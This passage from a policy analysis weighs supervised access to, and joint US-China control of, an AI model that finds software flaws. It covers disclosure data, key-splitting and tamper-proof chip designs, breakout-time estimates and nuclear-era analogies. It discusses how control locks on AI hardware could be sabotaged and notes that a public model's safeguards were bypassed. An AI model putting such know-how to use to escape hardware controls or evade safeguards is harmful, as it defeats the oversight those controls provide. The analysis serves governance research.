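| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms Mosk identified by name | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | No effect |

The 120% estimate amounts to about 36 extra disclosures a month for each Glasswing firm, which had averaged 29 before. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. The firms' own security teams went from about 4 published finds a month to 32, which is the clearest sign that the firms were finding new flaws themselves.

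The 40% and 120% estimates are closer than they look because they cover different periods. Compared with Chinese firms, disclosures were only about 27% higher in the first month of access and 68% higher in the second. Most of the rise came later, after the non-Chinese comparison had ended. The 40% estimate is also less certain, since it could plausibly be due to chance according to one of Mosk's two statistical tests.

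The comparison with China probably measures more than the effect of Mythos, because Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Mosk accounted for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, but stronger public models followed in April and May. The 120% figure may therefore partly reflect Chinese firms' exclusion from American AI in general. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, disclosed about 28 flaws a month before April and more than 700 a month from June to September. It may have gained access to Mythos in June or used other models.

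Chinese firms also disclose flaws under different rules, and a government order to hide them would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison. Mosk found no sign of such an order. Recorded flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month in the six months before the launch to 193 in the six months after, and independent researchers reported more of them. Public records wouldn't include flaws that China withheld from every database.

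Chinese software therefore did not get worse in absolute terms, but its makers missed out on extra repairs. The 27 named Chinese firms each disclosed an average of five flaws a month, so if access had raised that by 120%, each would have disclosed about six more a month. This estimate is rough, since a first search with a strong model might find more flaws in code that fewer people have examined.

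Firms without access may have received some of the benefit indirectly. After the launch, outside researchers who had specialised in Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They also reported more flaws in Chinese products, but that result comes from only a few researchers. Part of the fall in reported flaws in Glasswing firms' code may continue an earlier trend.

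It is less clear that access prevented attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because the firms were publishing many more flaws that nobody was attacking. The data rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

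### More flaws than anyone can repair

Finding flaws helps defence only if somebody repairs them. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). CNA reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July, based on a survey of some partners. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot measure the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software.

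By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 97 of them (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled to about 4,460. Checking possible flaws is slow too. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 that Anthropic's models had produced, and confirmed 6,009.

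VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217, using only flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger seems to lag, since VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, two of which attackers had exploited. VulnCheck's criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanner, which leaves more of the checking to them. Duplicates marked in the ledger also rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, so other people had apparently found many of the same flaws.

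Mosk found that vendors repaired flaws as quickly as before, but only among publicly recorded flaws. If the United States tested Chinese banks' software, the banks might receive hundreds of valid reports and take months to deal with them. In the meantime, the Americans would know about every reported flaw that was still unrepaired.

### A supervised test of Chinese software

*Before parity*, an essay published in China Books Review the month before the May 2026 Trump-Xi summit, contains the most specific public proposal for supervised access. The United States would offer highly controlled use of Mythos in exchange for Chinese restraint, at a time when Washington was likely to tighten its chip controls. The two governments would negotiate a list of systemically important Chinese firms, possibly including large banks. Anthropic's engineers would run the model on those firms' code, with a cap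 on how many tokens (pieces of text) it could read and write. The essay does not specify who would be told about the flaws the model found or how the firms would repair them.

The choice of code could help either side attack the other. China would have to name the systems it most wanted to protect, giving an American hacking unit a useful list of targets. China could also submit code that was not its own. A Chinese bank's software probably includes Linux and other open-source programs that American banks also run, so any flaw in those programs could be used against either country. Anthropic could reduce this risk by reporting such flaws to the programs' maintainers before it told the bank, or at the same time. This would also be a good test of China's intentions, since a government interested in defence should have little objection.

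The engineers running the model would need access to the code, because the model has to read it. Running the model remotely from an American data centre would protect its weights but send copies of the code to the Americans. Running it in China would mean taking the weights there, where Chinese intelligence could try to steal them. Even if Anthropic promised to delete the code, a US agency might demand a copy or steal one, and could search it again years later with a better model. This may be the largest offensive gain for the United States, because the copy could still reveal other flaws after China patched those from the first test.

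The engineers and the token cap would limit what China could gain at this step. Chinese firms could not point the model at American software or collect enough of its answers to train a copy. But the cap would also make the test less thorough. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, and models often find a flaw on one attempt and miss it on the next. A bank that received a short list of flaws would not know whether its software was otherwise safe or the engineers had run out of tokens.

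China could check every flaw on the list by triggering it on a spare machine, but could not easily check that the list was complete. Suppose the model found 50 flaws and an American agency persuaded Anthropic to leave out the best three. The other 47 would all be real, and the bank would have no direct evidence that anything was missing.

The bank could try to catch this by planting flaws it already knew about. Suppose it planted 20 and the American side secretly held back 10% of what the model found. If the model found all 20, the chance that at least one would be missing from the report is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But if the model finds only 80%, an honest report would omit an average of 4 of the 20 and a dishonest one 5.6. The bank could not reliably tell these apart from a single test. An agency would also keep the most useful flaws, not a random 10%, so the planted flaws would have to look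 just as useful.

Anthropic's public ledger of hashes would not solve this either, since a supplier that wanted to hide a flaw would not list it. China's best check would be to search the same code with its own models and ask why any flaws it found were missing from the American report.

The list of flaws would spread beyond the bank. Chinese rules require software makers to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to Mosk. A hacking unit could then exploit a flaw in a Chinese router or banking program wherever foreigners used it. The rules also forbid sharing flaw details with overseas organisations other than the product's maker, so China might need an exception for a test in which American engineers see everything.

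The Chinese firms should write and install the patches themselves, because an American patch could contain a new flaw. Until the firms finished, the American side could exploit the unpatched flaws or pass them to someone who would. It would also know that the flaws might soon be patched, which in Axelrod and Iliev's model is a reason to use them sooner. Testing a few systems at a time, and waiting for the firms to patch those before testing more, would keep the number of known, unpatched flaws small.

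### Sharing the model, the flaws or the patches

The test in *Before parity* amounts to sharing reports of flaws. The United States could share more by letting China use the model directly, or less by sharing only patches.

| What the owner shares | Defensive use to the rival | Offensive use to the rival | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Searches any of its own software | Searches anyone's software if the safeguards fail | Any code the rival submits |
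| Reports of flaws | Repairs the flaws on the list | Attacks others who have the same flaws and have not patched | Which of the rival's systems may still be open |
| Patches | Repairs software that both sides use | Works backwards from the patch to the flaw | Little |

Direct use of the model is the most valuable option for defence and the hardest to limit. Anthropic admitted in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse (quoted in Help Net Security). The June order came after someone found a way around such safeguards on a public model. A state intelligence service would probably try harder and longer than an ordinary user to find another. The model's owner could watch for misuse, but by the time it noticed any, the rival might already know about the software flaws the model had found.

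Sharing reports of flaws is safer than giving the rival access to the model, because the rival gets answers about particular code but can't ask about any code it chooses. The owner can also decide how much detail to include. Showing which line is wrong is enough for a repair, whereas including a finished exploit would save an attacker work. The recipient may still want proof that the flaw is real, which Anthropic's engineers could demonstrate on an isolated machine without handing over the exploit.

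China already gets patches for shared software such as Linux without any agreement between governments. China Books Review acknowledges this, but adds that China's push for homegrown software may make the country more vulnerable. Patches for shared software would not help with homegrown programs, but a supervised test could cover them.

Sharing patches is probably the best choice for software that both countries use, because the owner has to repair it anyway and a private warning to Beijing would add risk. Reports from a supervised test would help much more with software used only in China, and a leaked flaw in it would do little harm to Americans. A first agreement could limit the test to the parts of the code that nobody outside China runs.

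### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research into shooting down nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and then use its shield against the few Soviet missiles that survived. Reagan admitted in the speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive, and his answer was to share the technology. When he defended the idea in a 1984 election debate, his opponent, Walter Mondale, objected to giving the Soviet Union America's most advanced technology.

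Reagan made the offer more specific in a letter to Mikhail Gorbachev in July 1986. Both countries would limit themselves to research and testing for five years. After that, a country that wanted to deploy a missile shield would have to propose a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating all offensive ballistic missiles. If two years of talks failed, either could deploy after giving six months' notice.

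At their summit in Reykjavik that October, Reagan again promised to share SDI. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the promise seriously because the Americans would not even share oil-drilling equipment, digitally guided machine tools or milking machines. He wanted SDI confined to the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

Gorbachev had good reasons for his disbelief. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, years before anyone could build the shield, and he could not bind his successors or Congress. By the time the Soviet Union learned whether the United States would keep its promise, the United States might already have the shield and no longer need Soviet cooperation. Patell and Guest's power shift and type shift problems both apply. The terms also allowed the United States to deploy the shield if the talks about sharing it failed.

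A Chinese official could make Gorbachev's argument about Mythos today. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic does not sell Chinese companies even its ordinary models, so an offer to share Anthropic's most dangerous model would look odd. The White House's alarm over the Singapore request also suggests that an American president who made the offer would face objections like Mondale's.

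But Mythos already exists, whereas SDI was a plan. The United States could use it to test one Chinese firm's software within weeks, so China would not have to trust a promise about the next decade. If Washington then ended the arrangement, the firm would keep its repairs, while a shared missile shield would probably have needed American parts and updates for years.

The two technologies also affect the balance of power differently. A working shield would have threatened the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so sharing it late could have been disastrous. Fixing software flaws at banks and power companies does not threaten anyone's missiles. However, Reagan was offering a system meant mainly to stop attacks, while anyone who reads a flaw report can learn from it how to start one. The comparison helps explain why a rival might disbelieve an offer, but it doesn't show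 that a small supervised test would fail as Reagan's offer did.

### Waiting for parity or acting earlier

*Before parity* argues against extending cooperation too early. Chinese hackers have spied widely and planted access in American networks, which China Books Review says sets a high bar for trust. Drawing on the nuclear age, it concludes that credible talks on governance and control will have to wait until China has comparable capabilities. Until then, Washington should link deeper cooperation to measurable changes in Chinese hacking. A country that is behind also has little to offer in return and may use any help mainly to catch up.

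The nuclear record supports this only partly. The first treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons came in 1972, when the two arsenals were roughly equal. But the two countries had already agreed to ban atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads. Rivals can evidently reach limited agreements well before parity, at least when both sides benefit and cheating is easy to detect.

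The essay recommends that the two leaders agree early on a catch-up period for defenders whenever a new model's capabilities pass a defined threshold, with China making the same commitment in case it takes the lead. It also warns that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has to sabotage American AI. That is an argument for offering some help before parity.

The offer also loses value as Chinese models improve. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 assessment by the British and American governments of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of building browser exploits, compared with 24% for the previous best downloadable model. It did not achieve full code execution, the most serious result, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models averaged 20. It completed AISI's 32-step simulated company attack once in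 ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. Within weeks another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits for browser flaws. A Chinese bank would therefore have gained far more from a test with Mythos Preview in April than in September.

China can check the results better as its own models improve, but it also needs them less. Without a strong model, it would largely have to trust that an American report was complete. At parity, it could check the report well but would hardly need it. Supervised access is therefore most useful in between, when the rival's models can find many of the same flaws but still miss important ones. China was probably in that position by the summer of 2026, and each new American model may put it there again for a few months.

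This favours acting before parity, but with tests small enough that neither side loses much if the other cheats. The United States could begin by running its newest model on one program that only Chinese banks use, then wait for the banks to patch it before testing another. China could search the same program separately and compare its findings with the American report. If the report included nearly everything the Chinese models found, Beijing would have some reason to accept a second test. If serious flaws were missing, China would have lost the secrecy of one program's code.

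## Holding one capability under joint control

Joint control would require both rivals' consent before an AI system could be used in an attack, whereas under supervised access its owner can still decide to attack alone. No case of joint control is publicly known, so the evidence consists mainly of engineering proposals and the history of nuclear weapons.

### Four ways to divide control

The rivals could own a laboratory together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a multinational laboratory that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, with its member states banning such work everywhere else. Shared ownership can settle who pays and who benefits, but the host country could still seize the model by force, and staff would return home knowing how to build another.

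The partners could instead keep the model in a single data centre, perhaps in a neutral country, with guards and engineers from both sides. A slow connection to the outside would make the weights hard to steal. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection carries 10,000 bits a second, or about 1,250 characters of text, copying them would take about 50 years. But the same connection would slow down an attack that used thousands of copies of the model at once.

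Encryption can divide control without relying on guards. The partners encrypt the weights and split the key into two strings, both of which are needed to recover it. Suppose the key is 1011. One state gets a random string, 0110, and the other gets 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random string differ. Comparing the two strings in the same way gives back 1011. Either string alone is compatible with all 16 possible four-digit keys, so neither state learns anything about the key from its own string. Real keys are much longer, but the method is the same. Its weakness is that the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer can then copy them.

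Specially protected chips could close that gap. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which handles everything going in and out. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip. The processor could block a large training run unless several states had signed the request. It could also stop the AI chip if it did not receive a software update every three months, and those updates could require the states' signatures too. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible, but that very strong physical security could take several years to develop.

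### One request through a two-key system

A realistic system would combine these designs. Suppose a criminal gang has locked hospital computers in Chicago and Wuhan, and an American team wants to use the shared model to break into the gang's server and recover the unlocking codes.

The team first writes a proposal that gives the server's address, the permitted actions (entering the server and copying the codes, but changing nothing else), a 48-hour limit and a maximum amount of computing power.

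Each government then decides whether to approve it. Beijing would want to be sure that none of its own agencies uses that server. If Beijing refuses without giving a reason, Washington may conclude that the address matters to China. If both governments agree, each signs the exact text with its own secret key. Changing one digit of the address would invalidate both signatures.

To carry out the request, the guarantee processors check the signatures and the time limit, combine the two half-keys inside the enclosure and load the model. A gateway blocks traffic to any address except the approved one. The gateway is necessary because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, hardware used to look for vulnerabilities cannot detect whether its user means to repair or exploit them. If the gang has moved to another server, the run stops and the team has to submit a new request.

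The system records every command and result, and both governments get a copy. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so nobody can delete one unnoticed. After 48 hours the devices erase the combined key. However, the record contains a working exploit, which either government could use alone against anyone whose software has the same flaw. The governments could prevent this by keeping the technical details sealed and reporting the flaw to the software's maker, though they would then lose the exploit.

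An attack might take hours, but approval could take weeks if the two governments distrust each other. A two-key system therefore suits shared problems such as criminal gangs better than a fast-moving crisis.

### Copied weights and secret programmes

A state that copies the weights can run the model without anyone's consent. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that tampering with one device may be enough to extract a powerful model. They suggest that inspectors thoroughly test a random sample of new devices, for example one in a thousand. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 0.1%. Sampling can therefore catch a state that needs many altered chips to train a forbidden model,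 but it does little to stop one that only wants to steal the weights.

Either partner could also secretly build a second system outside joint control. This is easier to do with a hacking system than with the most advanced AI, because a hacking system needs less computing power. Petrie and colleagues expect protected chips to govern only the most computing-intensive systems. Joint control would therefore restrict only abilities beyond those of openly downloadable models such as GLM 5.3, and inspectors might struggle to find a small secret programme.

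### Trusting the locks

Both sides would have to trust hardware that one of them could have sabotaged. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. The blocs could also put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Such duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

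Even then, a state whose signature is needed for every update could secretly find a flaw that opens many of the devices, veto the repair, and become the only state that the rules do not bind. Aarne and Petrie fear that even the possibility of this could push other states into drastic action.

Joint control is harder to maintain over an offensive AI model, because the model may be the best available tool for finding flaws in the locks that stop any one state from using it alone. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* proposes that AI systems worldwide should refuse to look for flaws in equipment that verifies an agreement, but concedes that engineers need to study the same flaws to strengthen the equipment. The partner states could search the locks together and repair any flaws they found, but each would still have good reason to search separately and keep the results secret.

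### When one partner is attacked

If China attacked the United States, it would be very unlikely to approve an American request to use the shared model to retaliate. It would probably also refuse if one of its close partners were responsible. Each state would therefore want to keep a separate capability for retaliation, which would make the shared one less important.

The partners could allow emergency use without consent, but only for defence, which in practice would mean letting the victim search its own software for flaws. They would have to agree in advance on a list of programs it could search because, as with supervised access, the victim could otherwise submit code that was not its own.

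The two states would also have to decide what happens when one of them stops cooperating. If the chips need regular signatures from both states, either state can shut the system down by not signing. This protects a state that suspects cheating, but it also lets a state switch off its rival's defensive tool just before an attack. If the chips keep running without signatures, refusing to sign soon does little to stop the other state from using the system.

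### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to get a capability it can use alone after it leaves an agreement or starts cheating on it. If this is shorter than the time the other side needs to notice and respond, the first state has a period in which only it can attack.

In the table's illustrative example, states A and B share a model that is stronger than either's own, and B breaks out. The example assumes that either state would need 3 to 8 months to match the shared model by itself, in line with the estimated gap between Chinese and American models, and that A notices the breakout after two months.

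| What B does | When B can attack alone | When A can match B | How long only B can attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains an equally strong model | Month 3 to 8 | Month 5 to 10 | 2 months |
| Copies the shared weights | Month 0 | Month 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 months |
| Copies the weights, but A can then unlock the shared model alone | Month 0 | Month 2 | 2 months |

If B copied the shared model's weights, that would be much more dangerous than if it trained a rival model, unless A could quickly unlock the shared one. A neutral country could hold spare half-keys to let A do this, and joint control would then become parity, with each state able to use the model alone. But the neutral country would have to decide whether B had really cheated, and A could falsely accuse B to get the model for itself.

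The real times could be longer, because Chinese developers have caught up partly through distillation, which would not work if the shared model's answers stayed inside a sealed data centre. They could also be shorter, because engineers who had worked on the shared model would know how to build another. Even two months would be enough time to break into many networks and leave hidden access behind.

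A fast response also makes cheating less attractive. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement holds if a defecting state has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated AI development has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and participants value winning at not much more than 1.5 times the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar limit. If the agreement is worth 1, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, a defector expects 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.01, almost the same as the 1 it would get by staying.

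Governments may fear a race in hacking tools less than a race towards superintelligence. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, the agreement holds only if a defector's chance of winning is below 1 / (0.98 × 1.5), or 68%. An agreement limited to hacking may therefore need faster detection than one covering all advanced AI.

### The plans to share atomic energy in 1946

The United States once proposed putting all of atomic energy under international ownership. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that prepared the American position. He gave much of the work to a board under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas in their report, which the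 government published in March.

The board doubted that a promise not to make bombs would be enough if countries ran their own uranium plants. The same plants could serve peaceful or military purposes, so inspectors would have to follow the material everywhere and guess each government's intentions. The Acheson-Lilienthal report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. Inspection would be much simpler, because any national plant that could make bomb material would break the rules, whatever its purpose.

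The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have clear warning and could respond with plants of their own. The plan's safety therefore depended more on breakout time than on punishment.

The United States would reveal what it knew in stages, first the theoretical knowledge other countries needed to discuss the plan, then practical knowledge as the Authority took over each part of the industry. It could keep making bombs at first, and the report left open when production would have to stop.

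President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch made important changes to it and presented it on June 14. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violations, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and work out controls separately. The veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, probably about nine, so Gromyko's order would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one, while Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its programme when the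 Americans still had theirs.

In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. On December 25 Soviet physicists started their first reactor. A few days later the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

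One explanation for the failure is Baruch's changes. Acheson thought the demand for punishment would almost certainly rule out Soviet agreement. The United States and its friends had a majority at the UN, so without a veto the Soviet Union could have faced a war that its rivals had voted for. But Gromyko also objected to international ownership and intrusive inspection, both in the original report.

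Another explanation is that neither country would have accepted any workable plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb. In the summer of 1946, Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Nobody made Stalin a better offer, so the evidence about him, though strong, does not show how he would have answered one.

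The dispute over who should go first could easily return with AI. The United States would probably want working inspections before it put its best model under shared control, and China would be reluctant to reveal its data centres as long as the United States could still attack alone. The two countries could at least avoid the dispute over punishment by giving each a veto over using the shared model but not over punishing cheating. They could agree in advance that either may leave if the other cheats.

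International ownership would be harder for AI than for uranium, because models can be copied and a private AI industry already exists, whereas in 1946 there was almost no private atomic industry to take over. AI chips are more comparable to uranium than models are. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making them, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But controlling new chips would not recall models people have already downloaded.

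### NATO's dual-key weapons

The United States has shared control of nuclear weapons with allies. Between 1958 and 1963 Britain hosted 60 American-built Thor missiles. British crews operated them, but an American officer kept the key that armed the warhead, so a launch needed both countries. Italy and Turkey hosted Jupiter missiles under similar arrangements.

These arrangements had practical weaknesses even between allies. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 were alarmed to find allied aircraft ready to take off with American bombs, in some cases guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

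The second key gave Britain a veto over the Thor missiles, but the United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons that it could use without asking London, and Britain had its own bombers. Both could accept this because they feared the same enemy and did not expect to attack each other. The United States and China would each worry mainly about an attack by the other, so a veto over one shared AI system would reassure them very little if each kept another system under its sole control. NATO's experience is good evidence that two governments can operate a two-key system for years, but weak evidence that such a system would restrain rivals.

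### Current proposals for multinational AI

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is the most detailed recent proposal for American and Chinese control of AI. The group published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the authors see a roughly 5% to 20% chance of anything like it happening.

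The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both could inspect. They would set a limit on AI capabilities and raise it at the same rate. A country might hide the other 1.5% of its chips, but by the plan's estimate, a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate is for superintelligence, and useful hacking tools could come much sooner.

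Under Plan A, American and Chinese companies would keep training their own models rather than share one, and Kokotajlo wants several countries to have roughly equal AI. The plan is closer to parity in which each side can shut the other down. In Forethought's description, almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China's data centres would be in Canada, under the same kind of American control. If one country cheated, the other could stop sending messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

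Forethought doubts that a country would carry out this threat, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. The plan also lets the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033. On the AI Futures Project's own estimates, that growth would make a race after a breakdown about 25 times faster, so slow detection would be much more dangerous than it is today.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no fixed procedure for settling disputes short of cheating; in one example, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other by phone. It also points out that China might gain by triggering mutual destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better procedure.

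Alexander's account has no separate rule for offensive hacking. The general limit on capabilities and the constant monitoring of what AI systems do would cover it. Kokotajlo suggests that the two countries could later agree not to train AI to be very good at persuasion. They could add a similar limit on hacking, although hacking skill would be hard to separate from general coding skill.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a more centralised project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His "Intelsat for AGI" is named after the international satellite organisation and would develop AI that can do almost any economically useful task (AGI). Its nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt its model weights and divide them so that two-thirds of the founders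 would have to agree to unlock them. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, and every founder would have access to kill switches.

MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The other founders would have 15% of the votes, so the United States could just reach two-thirds if they all supported it. China could join later, but it could not block a major decision by itself even if it bought the entire 23% on sale. Allies would therefore share control under American leadership, much as they do in NATO. The encryption rule favours the United States less than the voting rule does, because six other founders could unlock the weights without it.

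The draft treaty does cover some offensive use. Countries outside the project would lose its benefits if they carried out cyberattacks on members. The project would also promise countries in good standing not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. States disagree about whether spying on a country's network violates its sovereignty, so the promise might still allow the most common kind of hacking.

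MacAskill's proposal for a global convention, published by Forethought on the same day, involves a month of talks, not a shared system. The United States would commit in advance to pausing advanced AI development for a month once experts judged that very rapid AI progress was beginning. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights. The treaties they drafted would cover new weapons of mass destruction and other highly disruptive technologies. The proposal does not name cyber weapons, though they could count among these technologies. MacAskill accepts that the pause would give rivals an extra month to try to steal weights, and expects the United States to have the final say.

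Some proposals would avoid building a shared capability. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous research, while keeping current safe uses. MIRI admits that this would give up the American lead and that inspections could leak secrets. The agreement would limit future hacking skill but leave today's models in use. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes the view that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI, and suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. That separation would be especially hard for tools that find software flaws.

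Domestic politics may be as difficult as the engineering. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that in the United States, companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the budget and courts protect property. A president could not simply hand a Chinese official the second key to an American company's model.

### Objections from states left outside

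A two-key system protects only the states that hold the keys. If the United States and China agreed on a target in India or Brazil, the shared model would make the attack easier, and neither would have much reason to warn the victim. States without a key might therefore feel safer with two separate rivals, each of which might help them against the other.

MacAskill concedes that his list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks a small group may be the only feasible way to get any international control. Alexander describes the other countries in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which would follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Under Belfield's proposal, countries without approved AI regulation could not import advanced chips. Excluded countries could reasonably object that a few governments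 would keep the most dangerous tools and decide who could buy advanced chips. Those that could afford it might build their own systems in response.

Giving more countries a key would answer part of this objection, but it would make the system harder to use. Suppose each country has a 90% chance of approving a justified request, independently of the others. Two countries would both approve 81% of such requests, but nine would all approve only 39%. If approval from any six of the nine were enough, the figure would rise to 99%, but six countries could then attack any of the other three.

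Additional powers would also complicate the threat to destroy a cheating state's data centres. Forethought considers a case in which Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. In that case, the United States could no longer shut down Europe's AI without China's help, and Europe and China could cheat together.

Outsiders might more easily accept a narrower rule, under which the partners could use the shared system only against targets on their own territory or in a country that had also signed the request. If the gang's server were in Brazil, Brazil would have to sign before the American team could break in. This would slow the operation and might expose it to a leak, but it would give Brazil a veto over attacks on its territory.

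## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

If the United States and China agreed to limit their hacking tools, each would want to check that the other was complying. But neither would want foreign inspectors to read its secret exploits, because anyone who has seen an exploit can patch the flaw it uses. The difficulty depends partly on what the agreement limits.

### What evidence each kind of limit would leave

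| What the agreement limits | Example of a rule | Evidence of cheating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | At most 50 secret exploits, or no copy of a certain model's weights | A file | The file could be on any computer |
| Training | No training run above a set size | Thousands of chips running for months | A small run that improves hacking skill looks like ordinary work |
| Computing power | All AI chips at declared sites | Sales records, buildings, power lines, cooling equipment | Small sites look like other buildings |
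| Targets | No break-ins at power grids | Traces in the victim's network | The victim may not find them, or may blame the wrong state |
| Use | Spying allowed, sabotage banned | Damage | The evidence comes after the harm |

The limits that are easiest to check do the least to restrict hacking. Training a leading model takes many chips and months of work, which are hard to hide. But a state could obey a limit on training and still attack with a model it already had. A ban on breaking into power grids addresses the danger directly, but checking compliance requires the victim to detect the intrusion and work out who was behind it.

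### Why counting works for missiles but not for exploits

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how 24 military technologies affected attempts at arms control. Inspectors have to look more closely when the military version of a technology resembles the civilian one. They also see more unrelated secrets when the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely.

Long-range missiles became easier to limit when they stopped looking like space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both missile and space sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known open pads.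 American analysts could tell them apart from a distance, so the United States stopped demanding inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

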